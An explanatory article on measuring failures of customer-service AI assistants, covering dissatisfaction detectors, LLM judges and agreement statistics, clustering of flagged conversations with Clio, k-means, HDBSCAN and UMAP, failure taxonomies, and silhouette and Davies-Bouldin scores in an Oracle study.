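A vendor could truthfully advertise 96% recall and 74% precision, yet a customer like the retailer would get 2,000 flags a day, four-fifths of them wrong. With the two examples, GPT-4o missed a third of the frustrated conversations but raised far fewer false alarms. Newer models may have better error rates, but a buyer should still ask how common failures were in the test data.

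Results look much weaker when they are checked against customers' own ratings. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 support conversations, compared a model's predicted satisfaction with customers' ratings, about 9% of which were low (1 to 3 out of 5). The model caught 31% of the low-rated conversations, and 51% of those it flagged had in fact been rated low. Sentiment analysis caught 30%, and 29% of its flags were correct. The study reports that predicted satisfaction agreed with the customer 91% of the time on whether a conversation was good or bad, but a program that called every conversation good would agree about as often.

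The predictions are still useful for deciding what to read first. Customers had given low ratings to 86% of the conversations the model scored lowest, and to about 3% of those it scored highest. A reviewer who reads only the lowest-scored conversations will waste little time but will miss most of the unhappy customers.

Differences between the companies, customers and models may explain part of the gap between 96% and 31% recall. Another likely cause is that expert labelers and software both judge from the text, while a customer can be unhappy without writing anything to show it. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed such a reply, so random guessing would score about 17.8% on the study's measure, average precision across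 all possible cutoffs. The best detector scored only about 33%, and GPT-5.1, given the user's message alone, scored about 26%.

Some methods improved a good deal when they compared each message with the user's previous one. One that looks for unusual messages rose from 20% to 33%. In one dialogue, a user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, received it, and replied only "SHORTER". That is an abrupt change from a full request, even though the word itself isn't negative. These were general chats with few labeled examples, so customer service may be easier or harder.

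Politeness can also mislead these systems. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) describes a method that estimates satisfaction from plain-language cues, including the user saying "Thank you", as the boots customer did. The transcript model in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* scored some conversations too high because they were fluent and courteous, even though the assistant or agent never finished the task. It scored others too low because the problem was still open, even though the customer was content with a useful referral.

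### Building and checking an LLM judge

An LLM judge can assess more than tone if its instructions specify what to check. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) prints the instructions for one such judge. The judge receives the assistant's instructions and policies, the customer's goal, the available tools and the full conversation, plus a rule-based report on the tool calls if there is one. It picks one of five outcomes: success, partial success, failure, a correct transfer to a person, or a correct statement that the request is out of scope. It also grades qualities such as tool use and communication from 1 to 5, and is told not to let a high mark on one raise another.

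Those instructions also limit the judge to information the assistant could see. That is a fair way to grade an assistant, but the judge would miss the refund fault because the answer matches the old article. To find out whether customers got the right answer, the retailer has to give the judge the current policy and ask separately, for example, whether every deadline in the reply matches it. A precise question like this is also easier for people to label than "Was the answer helpful?"

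To check the judge, several people first label the same conversations without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. Their raw agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. If two reviewers at the retailer each marked 4% of conversations as bad at random, they would still agree on 92% of all conversations.

Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

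Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 of the coffee brand's test conversations, and the two labelers agreed on 72, or 90%. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. At those rates, chance alone would give 74.2% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742), or about 0.61.

Seven of their eight disagreements concerned a real defect that one person caught and the other missed. A judge can therefore lose points for finding a failure that the human reviewers missed. The remedy is for reviewers to discuss the conversations they disagree on before anyone uses their labels to grade the judge. The three experts at the booking company also settled their differences this way, after scoring only 0.48 on a version of kappa for more than two people.

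The judge's agreement with people can then be compared with how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a general comparison of 54 language models as judges, found an average kappa of 0.80 between pairs of people across 1,994 items. It placed 27 of the models in its top tier for agreement with people. The sample needs to be large. In *DialFork* (2026), a judge agreed with annotators on one question slightly better than the annotators agreed with each other (0.71 against 0.59 on a statistic similar to kappa). But that comparison used 25 conversations, and the figure for agreement between annotators could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.28 to 0.86.

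Kappa treats a missed failure and a false alarm alike, so the team also needs the judge's recall and false-positive rate for the calculation above, ideally for each important type of conversation.

Switching to a new judge model can change all of these numbers. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's and GPT-5's grades of the same retail conversations on the same criteria. In one setup, GPT-4.1's average score for whether the assistant's clarifying questions were necessary was about four times GPT-5's. If a new judge at the retailer raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 6%, daily flags would rise from 800 to 896. A team still using the old rate in the formula would conclude that failures had risen from 4% to 5.3%, even though the assistant hadn't changed.

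The team should therefore rerun a fixed set of human-labeled conversations whenever the judge's model or instructions change. When the assistant's model changes, the team should also check the judge on fresh conversations, because the new model's mistakes may be harder for the judge to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states that a company can reuse a judge's measured error rates on another model's output only if those rates stay the same.

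### How judges do on customer-service conversations

Language-model judges do best when the answer is in the text. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), GPT-4o and human annotators graded summaries of 522 support cases by answering three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary was true to the conversation. An expert auditor supplied the reference labels. GPT-4o matched those labels more closely than the majority vote of three human passes on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times faster. In the Alibaba study, Wang and colleagues checked a language model's labels against human ones on samples of 500 and found a kappa of 0.88 for empathy and 0.82 for customer sentiment. One of the model's errors involved a customer who wrote "Hello" before asking why she couldn't use her red envelopes, a kind of digital gift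 money. The model took the greeting at face value and scored her as neutral, while the human labeler saw mild annoyance.

Singh and colleagues checked whether the assistant had solved the customer's problem, which neither of these tests did. They used 242 retail and telecom conversations between customers and voice assistants, and three trained annotators scored each one, at 24 to 36 minutes apiece. The two automated judges' averages were fairly close to the annotators' on whether the conversation took more turns than necessary. The judges were about twice as generous on user experience, and also too generous on whether the assistant achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. In one retail setup, the annotators' averages ran from 0.25 to 0.29, while both judges' were near 0.5. The study compares averages, and two graders can have the same average but disagree about every conversation,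 so even the close results don't show that a judge would flag the right ones.

Judges can also respond to things that shouldn't matter. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, had 18 language models grade human agents in 3,000 real contact-center transcripts. They then changed details such as the agent's name or how often the agent said "please", without changing the meaning. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Information about past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of verdicts, and instructions to be fair helped only modestly. A company can hide names and old scores from the judge but can't do much about writing style, which might also affect verdicts on assistants if a new release apologizes more.

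The worst detection figures come from the coffee-ordering assistant. In one batch of test conversations, the automatic gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers found 23 defects and the gate flagged none. Zhang and colleagues' own analysis suggests that the problem lay in how the LLM judge's findings were recorded and used, although they present these figures as the judge's recall. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so 113 of the 114 were recorded under "brand voice". The gate also didn't use the scores.

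Connecting the judge's notes to the gate would be an easy fix, but it could give reviewers more conversations than they can handle. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, while the two human labelers found defects in 19% and 11% of their sample. Many of the notes are probably false alarms, although people miss some defects and the samples differ.

The judge was also better at catching a problem visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, than one that requires comparing turns. If a customer asks for the price of a coffee, then asks two questions about caffeine and finally writes "just confirm my order", the judge has to refer back to earlier turns to identify the order the assistant had proposed. The test conversations contained an unusually large share of problems that require comparing turns, so the gate would probably do better with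 ordinary customers.

Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge the cart and the open order at each turn, and adding headings for errors in tracking the order, breaking safeguards and recovering from mistakes. They predict that with the headings alone, the judge would label problems correctly but catch few failures that span several turns. They have not yet tested either change.

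## Grouping bad conversations into types of failure

The invented retailer's detector flags 800 conversations a day, 480 of which are false alarms. A reviewer who reads the flagged chats in order of arrival might see the wrong refund deadline on Monday and again on Wednesday, with hundreds of unrelated chats in between, and never connect the two. Clustering software groups similar conversations, but they may have gone wrong for different reasons, so a cluster is only a possible failure type until someone has read part of it.

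Much of this work follows the design of Clio, a system from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Clio to find out what people ask Claude to do without having staff read the conversations. They acknowledge that other researchers had already combined clustering with model-written summaries for ordinary text. Clio applied this approach to millions of conversations with an assistant, with privacy protection at each stage.

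### From conversations to clusters

For a company's flagged conversations, the usual pipeline looks like this:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation in a sentence or two, answering a set question about it.
2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Software may compress the embeddings into shorter lists.
4. An algorithm groups embeddings that lie close together.
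5. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each group and gives the group a name.
6. A person reads some of the conversations and judges whether they belong together.

An embedding usually has several hundred numbers or more. The model that produces it has learned from large amounts of text to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Software often compares two embeddings, a and b, by the angle between them:

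cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity is 1 if a and b point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. "Can I send these boots back?" and "Is it too late to return my shoes?" should score high although they have few words in common. But "You have 30 days" and "You have 14 days" should also score high, even though one is the correct answer at the retailer and the other is the fault.

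Summaries help because a raw transcript is full of greetings, apologies and order numbers, all of which affect its embedding. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that the summarizing model may invent details or miss sarcasm, and no later step would correct these errors.

The optional third step often uses UMAP, short for uniform manifold approximation and projection. When each text is represented by hundreds of numbers, the distances to near and far points become hard to tell apart, so algorithms that look for crowded regions work less well. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors, perhaps 15, and gives closer neighbors stronger links. It then arranges the points in a space with fewer dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart, until most neighborhoods resemble the original ones. Five or ten dimensions are common for clustering, and two for a map on a screen.

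Such maps are easy to misread because UMAP mainly preserves which points are close together. The size of a group of points and its distance from the next group mean little. Clio forms its clusters first and uses its two-dimensional map only to let analysts browse them.

In the fifth step, the name may fit only part of the cluster. Dar advises reading examples from the cluster's center, its edge and places in between, because unrelated material tends to collect at the edge. He also recommends settling which records belong in each cluster before naming any, then reading all the names together, because a model that names each cluster separately can easily give two of them nearly the same name.

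### K-means and HDBSCAN

K-means, the algorithm in Clio, needs to know in advance how many clusters to make. That number is k. The algorithm starts with k provisional centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. In doing so it reduces this total:

J = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The inner sum covers the points x in cluster j, and μⱼ is the center of that cluster. J is the sum of the squared distances from every point to the center of its cluster. The result depends on the starting centers and may not be the lowest possible total, so people usually run k-means several times and keep the result with the lowest J.

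Minimizing squared distances favors splitting big, spread-out groups over separating small ones. Suppose 400 of the retailer's flagged conversations are about late parcels, and their embeddings lie evenly along a line one unit long. Another 100, about refund progress, are all at a single point. The 16 conversations with wrong refund deadlines that the detector catches are together at another point, one unit away from those 100. If k-means has one center left to place, cutting the parcel line in half lowers J by 25, but giving the refund fault its own center lowers it by only about 14. Splitting the parcel line therefore gives the lower J, and the 16 stay inside a cluster named something like "refund progress". One more center would separate them, but nobody knows beforehand that it is needed.

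HDBSCAN works from density instead, and it doesn't need a number of clusters. It first measures how crowded each point's surroundings are by taking the distance to, say, the point's fifth-nearest neighbor. This is the point's core distance. The algorithm then redefines the distance between any two points:

distance between a and b = the largest of core(a), core(b) and the ordinary distance

The change pushes isolated points further away and leaves crowded ones where they were. HDBSCAN joins all the points into one network, using the shortest links possible, and then removes links from the longest down, which breaks the network into pieces. A piece smaller than a chosen minimum size drops out, while a larger one counts as a possible cluster. The algorithm keeps the clusters that hold together longest as the links disappear, and it labels the remaining points as noise.

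In the example, HDBSCAN would find the 16 refund conversations as long as the minimum cluster size was 16 or less. Someone still has to guess that minimum, so the method replaces one difficult setting with another. It can also label a large share of the conversations as noise. A conversation labeled as noise had too few close neighbors, but it may still be a serious failure.

For a count of everything customers ask about, k-means is the easier choice because it assigns every conversation to a group, so the totals add up. Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods and found that k-means worked surprisingly well. They believe conversations form a continuous spread with few clear gaps. HDBSCAN seems better suited to searching flagged conversations for a new fault, since many of them are false alarms or one-off mistakes that belong in no group. Some false alarms will still cluster, such as complaints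 after a correct refusal, which tend to be similar.

### What the summary describes

The algorithm matters less than the question in the first step. It can only group what the summaries contain. Here are six invented conversations with the retailer's assistant, all about refunds, each summarized in two ways:

| Item | What the customer wanted | What the assistant did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boots | To know if she can still return them after three weeks | Gave a 30-day limit from an old help article |
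| Kettle | To know the last day to send it back | Asked again for an order number he had already given |
| Coat | To know when her refund will arrive, after posting the coat back on day 20 | Accepted the return as on time, using the old 30-day limit |
| Lamp | To know where his refund is | Asked three times for an order number he had already given |
| Scarf | To return a 25-day-old gift without a receipt | Gave the old 30-day limit |
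| Tent | To know whether her refund has gone through | Reported a pending refund as paid |

Grouping the conversations by summaries of what customers wanted would sort them by topic. The boots and the kettle would go together as questions about deadlines, the coat, lamp and tent would form a group about refund progress, and the scarf would be on its own. An editor who opened the deadline group would find two unrelated failures, one wrong date and one repeated question.

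Grouping the conversations by summaries of what the assistant did wrong would put the boots, coat and scarf together, because all three answers relied on the old article. The kettle and lamp would form a second group, and the tent would be alone. Each of the two groups would then have a fault that an editor or engineer could repair.

The Clio paper also notes that the question its system uses to summarize conversations influences which ones end up close together. It gives "What is the overall topic of the conversation?" and "What is the user's prompting style?" as two possible questions. The same conversations would produce different clusters for each.

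Dar's experiments show that text tends strongly to group by subject matter unless someone intervenes. He studied 10,515 runs in which AI systems judged whether warnings about security flaws in software were real. Text patterns written to capture what the systems were doing sorted their steps into activities, such as tracing data or recovering from an error, but clusters based on embeddings split the steps by what the code was about, such as database queries or web forms. To group steps by mistake instead, he hid file names and programming languages from the model that looked for mistakes, and told the software not to base categories on the subject. The software then sorted the 594 most suspicious steps into 28 kinds of mistake, including drawing a firm conclusion from a failed search.

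A prompt for summarizing failures at the retailer should likewise leave out the product and the reason for the customer's call. It should also allow the answer "no error found", because three in five of the flagged conversations went fine, and a model that must name a mistake in each one will invent some.

The harder problem is that the model needs enough information to detect the mistake. Like an LLM judge, it would probably find nothing wrong with the boots chat without the current policy. It also needs the retrieved documents to identify the old article as the cause. Without them, it would group this chat with those in which the assistant made up a deadline.

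Topics are still useful for finding where failures are concentrated. In Dar's data, the systems correctly judged only about a quarter of the warnings in some subject clusters, but nearly all of those about third-party or non-production code. To compare failure rates across topics, a company has to cluster good conversations as well as bad ones, because clusters of flagged chats alone would show how many refund conversations failed but not how many there were in total.

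Anthropic used topic clusters in a similar way to check its safety filters. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the filters flagged conversations with a language model's rating of how worrying the conversations were. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, staff found that the filters were wrongly flagging help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The retailer could look for topics where its own detector raises too many false alarms.

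### The 100 lowest-scoring conversations in one study

One study of customer-service chatbots clustered diagnoses of this kind. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, built a bot that answers questions about company finances and also tries to get a particular piece of information out of the customer. They took the 100 test conversations with the lowest satisfaction scores and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, give up to two reasons for each low score. They then clustered the reasons by meaning, and a doctoral student checked and refined the result. Four categories came out:

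- Identification failure (44%): the bot missed key information, a date or period, or what the customer mainly wanted.
- Goal inflexibility (25%): it pursued its own question and neglected the customer's.
- Repetitive questioning (17%): it asked again after the customer had refused to answer.
- Inadequate steering (14%): it failed to adapt when the conversation shifted, or to lead the customer toward its question.

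The software clustered reasons for failure, so it produced types of failure rather than a list of financial subjects. The percentages are much less informative about ordinary support. The last three categories largely concern a bot with its own goals for the conversation, which the retailer's assistant doesn't have. The bot in the study talked to simulated customers and six recruited participants, and nobody has checked whether live customers would have the same problems in the same proportions.

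The way the researchers chose the 100 conversations also shaped the result. Their satisfaction score was a formula:

satisfaction = (coherence + 5 × (1 − share of the bot's questions refused)) / 2

Coherence is scored from 1 to 5 on how naturally the bot's questions followed from the conversation, regardless of whether its answers were correct. A bot that stated a wrong refund deadline could still score 5 if it then asked a well-timed question that the customer answered. Conversations in which the customer refused to answer a question score low by design, which helps explain why repeated and badly timed questions make up much of the list.

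The largest category, at 44%, is also too broad to act on without splitting it further, because a missed date and a misunderstood request can have quite different causes. The percentages are probably shares of the reasons, not of the conversations, since they add up to 100 even though a conversation could have two reasons.

### What Clio's privacy rules do to rare faults

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of each summary and each cluster's description. The system drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final clusters. That check isn't conclusive, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is a follow-up about extracting private information from this kind of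 output.

The minimum cluster size causes the most trouble for a support team. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example threshold. The retailer's refund fault produces at most 16 flagged conversations a day, so a system that ran nightly with that threshold would always discard the cluster. The team would have to pool at least four days of conversations to detect the fault, and more if customers like the one with the boots leave happy and unflagged. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior.

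Anthropic turns off the size threshold and the final privacy check for its own safety investigations, and lets only a few authorized staff see the results. A retailer looking for failures is in a similar position because its reviewers have to read the traces in a cluster.

Clio's accuracy test also concerned topics. Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, and Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. It is unclear whether Clio would sort mistakes as well, because the text usually makes the subject clear but often doesn't reveal a mistake.

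Cost should be a smaller obstacle. Anthropic estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. At that rate, the retailer would pay about $5 to process a day's 10,000 conversations, though longer chats or a bigger model would raise the price.

### Sorting without a language model for every record

The tradeoffs are different for AI systems that work for hours and record thousands of steps. In its simplest mode, Dar's tool, Taxi, groups these steps without summarizing them. It computes an embedding for each step, runs k-means, and calls a language model only to name each cluster from a small sample near the center.

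Taxi's users found five problems that show what this can catch. In one, a cluster of nearly identical login failures came from a single expired access key. In another, a search tool wrongly reported that it had found nothing. The AI systems worked around the false result and often finished their tasks, so no single run looked like a failure. Users found most of the five problems using the simplest mode. These examples are the developer's own anecdotes, with no count of the problems that Taxi missed.

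Once categories exist, software has to assign each record to one of them. Dar compares four ways of doing it:

| Method | Cost per step | After an edit to the categories | Coverage | What defines a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Low, paid once | Cheap to redo | Every step | Closeness to a center |
| Text pattern | None | Cheap to redo | Only steps that match | Exact wording |
| Decision model | Medium | Run the model again | Every step | A written definition |
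| Full language model | High | Run the model again | Every step | A written definition |

A decision model takes a text and a question with fixed answers, and returns one of the answers with a probability. It takes little compute because it writes no explanation. Taxi adds "none of these" to the answers and leaves a step unsorted if the model is unsure. In one test, a decision model handled 11,760 steps in under five minutes. Dar still calls this part of Taxi experimental, and the ratings in the table are his judgments, not measurements.

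Text patterns work well on his data because much of what an AI system writes while using tools follows a template. Customers phrase the same complaint in many different ways, so patterns are less useful to the retailer on customers' messages than on the rest of the trace, where documents and tools have fixed names.

The methods also work well in sequence. Suppose a cluster of eight chats leads a reviewer to the old refund article. A plain search of the traces for that article's ID then finds the other conversations in which the chatbot retrieved it, including the boots chat, which nobody flagged. Before seeing the cluster, the reviewer wouldn't have known which article to search for. Dar also recommends using clusters and searches together.

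### Fixed lists and lists that models write

A company can also skip clustering and sort failures into a fixed list of types written in advance. "Wrong fact" then means the same thing in March and in June, so the team can see whether it is becoming more common. But the list has no category for failures its designers didn't foresee, which is how the coffee brand's suspected ordering bugs ended up under "brand voice".

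Language models can write the list of failure types instead. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for wrong answers on standard AI tests. A model receives the question, a reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It sets out what a right answer requires, finds the first major error in the wrong answer, and gives that error a short label. A model then drafts categories from a first batch of labels, revises them as more batches arrive, and reviews the final list. It assigns every label to a category, and can repeat the process within each category to get finer ones.

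Unlike clustering by embedding, this method produces a written definition of each category before any failures are sorted into it. A reviewer can dispute a definition more easily than a cluster center in a space of several hundred dimensions. But a model has to diagnose every failure first, so the problem with the boots chat can occur here too. If the diagnosis is wrong, the category will also be wrong.

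The results also support grouping failures by type of mistake. In three tests of knowledge and reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were closer to arithmetic slips or incomplete answers. Grouping the errors by topic would have hidden this.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also produced a fixed list of 17 error types from about 7,000 failures by 83 models. They recommend creating a new list to study one's own system and using the fixed list to compare systems or track changes over time. By their measure, the fixed list covered 95.2% of the failures. In a check of the assignments, a judge model chose between the assigned type and another type picked at random. It chose the assigned type 92% of the time, but guessing would have scored 50%.

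High coverage can mean only that the categories are broad. The retailer's refund fault would fit in the list's "factual error" category, along with every other false statement the assistant makes, but an editor needs to know that 16 of those statements gave the same wrong deadline.

Lists that models write for one system can be more specific. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which builds a list of failures from an AI system's own traces. It sorts the failures by whether the repair belongs in the surrounding software, the role of one component, or the system's knowledge of its task. The refund fault would come under task knowledge. The researchers built lists for six fields, and any two lists shared on average only 14% of their combined entries, which suggests that a list from one field would miss much of what goes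 wrong in another.

AdaMAST tests each list before use. Four language models label the same unseen traces, five at a time, and the list passes if their average kappa reaches 0.75 and it covers enough of the failures. Otherwise the software merges, adds or renames entries and tests the list again, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows only that models can apply the list consistently. The models could still all give the same wrong label, for example by marking the boots answer as fine because they lack the current refund policy.

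They therefore also compared the labels with those of human experts on an existing set of traces. Labels from AdaMAST's list reached a kappa of 0.68 with the experts, against 0.52 for the list that people had written for that set. The practical advantage was smaller in a test on programming tasks. An AI system solved 70% of the tasks with feedback based on AdaMAST's list, 68% with feedback based on a fixed list of 14 failures, and 60% with free-form comments. In that test, using a list of named failures made more difference than tailoring the list.

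None of these tests used customer-service conversations, where failures may be harder to diagnose than a wrong answer to a test question. A support team could reasonably keep a short, fixed list of failure types for its monthly figures, with "none of these" as an option, and cluster the conversations within each category, including that one. The refund fault would then count as a wrong fact in the monthly report and also appear as its own cluster, small enough for an editor to read in an afternoon.

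## Keeping the groups up to date and testing whether they are real

Clusters can change each time the software runs. Suppose the retailer's Monday run puts 60 complaints about late parcels in one cluster, and Tuesday's run produces one cluster of 35 about late parcels and another of 30 about lost ones. A manager following the late-parcel count can't tell whether deliveries improved or the software grouped the complaints differently. Keeping Monday's clusters fixed would make the counts comparable, but the software would then put complaints about a fault that began on Wednesday in the nearest old cluster or leave them unsorted.

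*From Outliers to Topics in Language Models* (2025) re-clusters a growing collection of news articles over nine successive periods and tracks the outliers, which are articles that don't yet fit any topic. Re-clustering lets new topics form, but it can also move the boundaries of old ones. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the cloud provider Oracle that instead keeps its existing clusters and repairs them one at a time.

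### How Oracle's system maintains its clusters

The first clusters came from 90,048 support chats between April and September 2024. A language model divided each chat into themes and extracted the customer's separate concerns, so a crashed server and a lost connection to storage counted as two. Removing repeats within each chat left about 148,200 concerns. The model sorted these into seven service groups: computing, networking, identity and security, storage, data services, billing and accounts, and "others". UMAP and HDBSCAN then formed 614 clusters within those groups, and the model named them.

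For the next 90 days, the system added 400 to 500 new chats a day:

1. The model extracts the concerns from each chat and assigns each one to a service group.
2. Software compares the concern's embedding with the centers of that group's clusters and shortlists the five closest.
3. The model reads the titles and descriptions of those five, then picks one and gives a reason, or rejects them all.
4. Rejected concerns go into a pool. After each update, the model checks whether at least 10 of them are similar enough to form a new cluster.

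The shortlist saves the model from reading up to 119 descriptions for every concern. The model's check then catches cases where two texts have similar embeddings but mean different things.

A cluster that keeps taking in new concerns may become too broad. The system looks for this only in service groups whose overall scores have fallen below a set standard. There it measures the average distance from a cluster's concerns to its center and compares it with earlier values:

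Z = (current average distance − earlier mean) / earlier standard deviation

If Z reaches 2, the model divides the cluster and writes a short explanation of the change. For example, it split one billing cluster into three, with refund delays and invoice errors in the first, renewals in the second and discount codes in the third.

This rule is better at detecting a cluster that is spreading overall than a small new fault inside a large cluster. Suppose the retailer used the same system to sort diagnoses of its assistant's mistakes, and the model put the new refund fault in an old cluster called "wrong information about returns". That cluster holds 1,000 diagnoses at an average distance of 0.40 from the center, and the standard deviation of its past averages is 0.02. On the first day, 16 refund-deadline cases arrive, each 0.60 from the center. The average rises only to 0.403, so Z is about 0.16.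 If nothing else joined the cluster, it would take 250 such cases, arriving over about 16 days, to trigger a split. If the model had rejected the match in step 3, the 16 cases would have been enough to form a new cluster that day.

The system also merges and prunes clusters. When the centers of two clusters in the same service group have a cosine similarity above 0.92, the model uses their descriptions and some sample concerns to determine whether to merge them. For example, it merged "Refund Not Received" with "Delayed Refund Processing". A cluster is considered for pruning if it has gained no concerns for 30 days and holds fewer than about 10. If the model classifies it as obsolete or incoherent, the system archives it so that people can still look it up.

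This design is more useful for keeping trends comparable over time than for saving money. By the study's estimates, the model calls for the first 90,000 chats cost about $61. Nearly all of that was for reading and sorting, and about $2 was for naming the 614 clusters. A company that stores its extracted concerns could re-cluster and rename them for very little, but it could no longer compare the new clusters directly with the old ones.

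### The silhouette score and the Davies-Bouldin index

Pattnayak and colleagues judge their clusters mainly by two standard scores, which both measure whether the points in a cluster are close together and far from other clusters. Neither score needs human labels.

The silhouette score starts with a single point. Let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then:

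s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a refund conversation is 0.2 from its own cluster on average and 0.8 from the nearest other one, its score is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. If the distances are 0.5 and 0.4, the score is (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.2, which suggests the conversation belongs in the other cluster. The score for a set of clusters is the average of its conversations' scores, and the maximum is 1.

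The Davies-Bouldin index compares clusters in pairs. Let S be the average distance from a cluster's points to its center, and M the distance between two centers. For clusters *k* and *l*, the ratio is:

R = (Sₖ + Sₗ) / Mₖₗ

The index is the average of each cluster's highest ratio with any other cluster, and lower is better. Suppose three clusters, A, B and C, have spreads of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The center of A is 1.0 from the centers of both B and C, which are 0.5 apart. The ratios are 0.5 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.8 for B and C. The highest ratio is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for both B and C, so the index is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.7.

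The main comparison in the Oracle study looks like a clear win for the full method:

| Method | Silhouette (higher is better) | Davies-Bouldin (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.28 | 1.34 |
| HDBSCAN alone | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| HDBSCAN after UMAP | 0.72 | 0.46 |

### Errors and missing details in the Oracle results

Pattnayak and colleagues report that the silhouette score rose by 0.44, or 111.7%, over k-means. The 0.44 is correct, but it is a gain of 157%. The 111.7% matches the gain over HDBSCAN alone. The reported 65.6% fall in the Davies-Bouldin index does match the comparison with k-means. The silhouette error understates the improvement shown in the table, so it is probably accidental.

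The choice of baseline matters more, because the k-means run covered all the concerns at once while the full method clustered each service group separately. An appendix gives scores for HDBSCAN alone within each service group, which average about 0.48 for silhouette and 0.78 for Davies-Bouldin. These are much better than the 0.34 and 1.12 in the main comparison, which presumably came from clustering all the concerns together. Against the fairer within-group baseline, adding UMAP raises the silhouette score by about half.

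The study also gives some inconsistent counts. It reports both 46 and 61 splits, but 61 is almost certainly right because the figures for the seven groups add up to it. It also reports both 31 and 34 merges. In the detailed account, the model approved 31 of 43 candidates, so 31 is more likely, but there is no breakdown to confirm it.

Pattnayak and colleagues don't state whether they calculated the scores on the original embeddings, each 768 numbers long, or on the shorter lists that UMAP produced. Because UMAP draws neighboring points together, it can improve both scores even if the groups are no more meaningful. The effect can be large. In *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, Contreras (2026) used UMAP and HDBSCAN on records of 619 khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept accounts. The same three clusters had a silhouette score of 0.82 after UMAP and 0.06 on the original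 27 measurements.

Results for text suggest that Oracle's 0.72 was also measured after UMAP. In *Text Clustering with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2024), the best groupings of several document collections had silhouette scores between about 0 and 0.17 on full-size embeddings. The grouping for a set of web pages scored only 0.07, even though it matched human labels well (0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). In *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models*, news articles scored between 0.50 and 0.57 after UMAP across nine embedding models. This is not proof, because Oracle's short, tidied-up concerns may cluster more tightly than whole documents.

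If the 0.72 was calculated after UMAP and the 0.34 on the original embeddings, the two scores aren't comparable. Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, prove that ranking groupings by scores from different embedding spaces can give the wrong order, even if the score ranks them perfectly within each space. They also show that, under certain conditions, silhouette scores shrink toward zero as the number of dimensions grows.

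A score calculated after UMAP can still be useful. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) compared models that turn data into embeddings and found that silhouette scores after UMAP closely tracked agreement with the true labels. It recommends checking this on a small labeled sample first, which would be sensible because the relationship can fail badly. When the text-clustering study grouped a small Llama 2 model's summaries of the same web pages, the silhouette score reached 0.55 but agreement with human labels was only 0.04.

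Pattnayak and colleagues don't report how many concerns HDBSCAN labelled as noise, meaning it left them out of every cluster, or how the scores treated them. Analysts commonly drop such points from the calculation, as *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) does. Beer, Krieger and colleagues (2025) warn in *DISCO* that this gives overly good scores to an algorithm that labels too much as noise, because only the easiest points are scored. Their alternative also scores each noise point by whether it lies in a sparse area away from the clusters. They add that silhouette and Davies-Bouldin assume round clusters and can underrate the irregular shapes that HDBSCAN finds. The scores that Pattnayak and colleagues report could therefore overrate or underrate their clusters.

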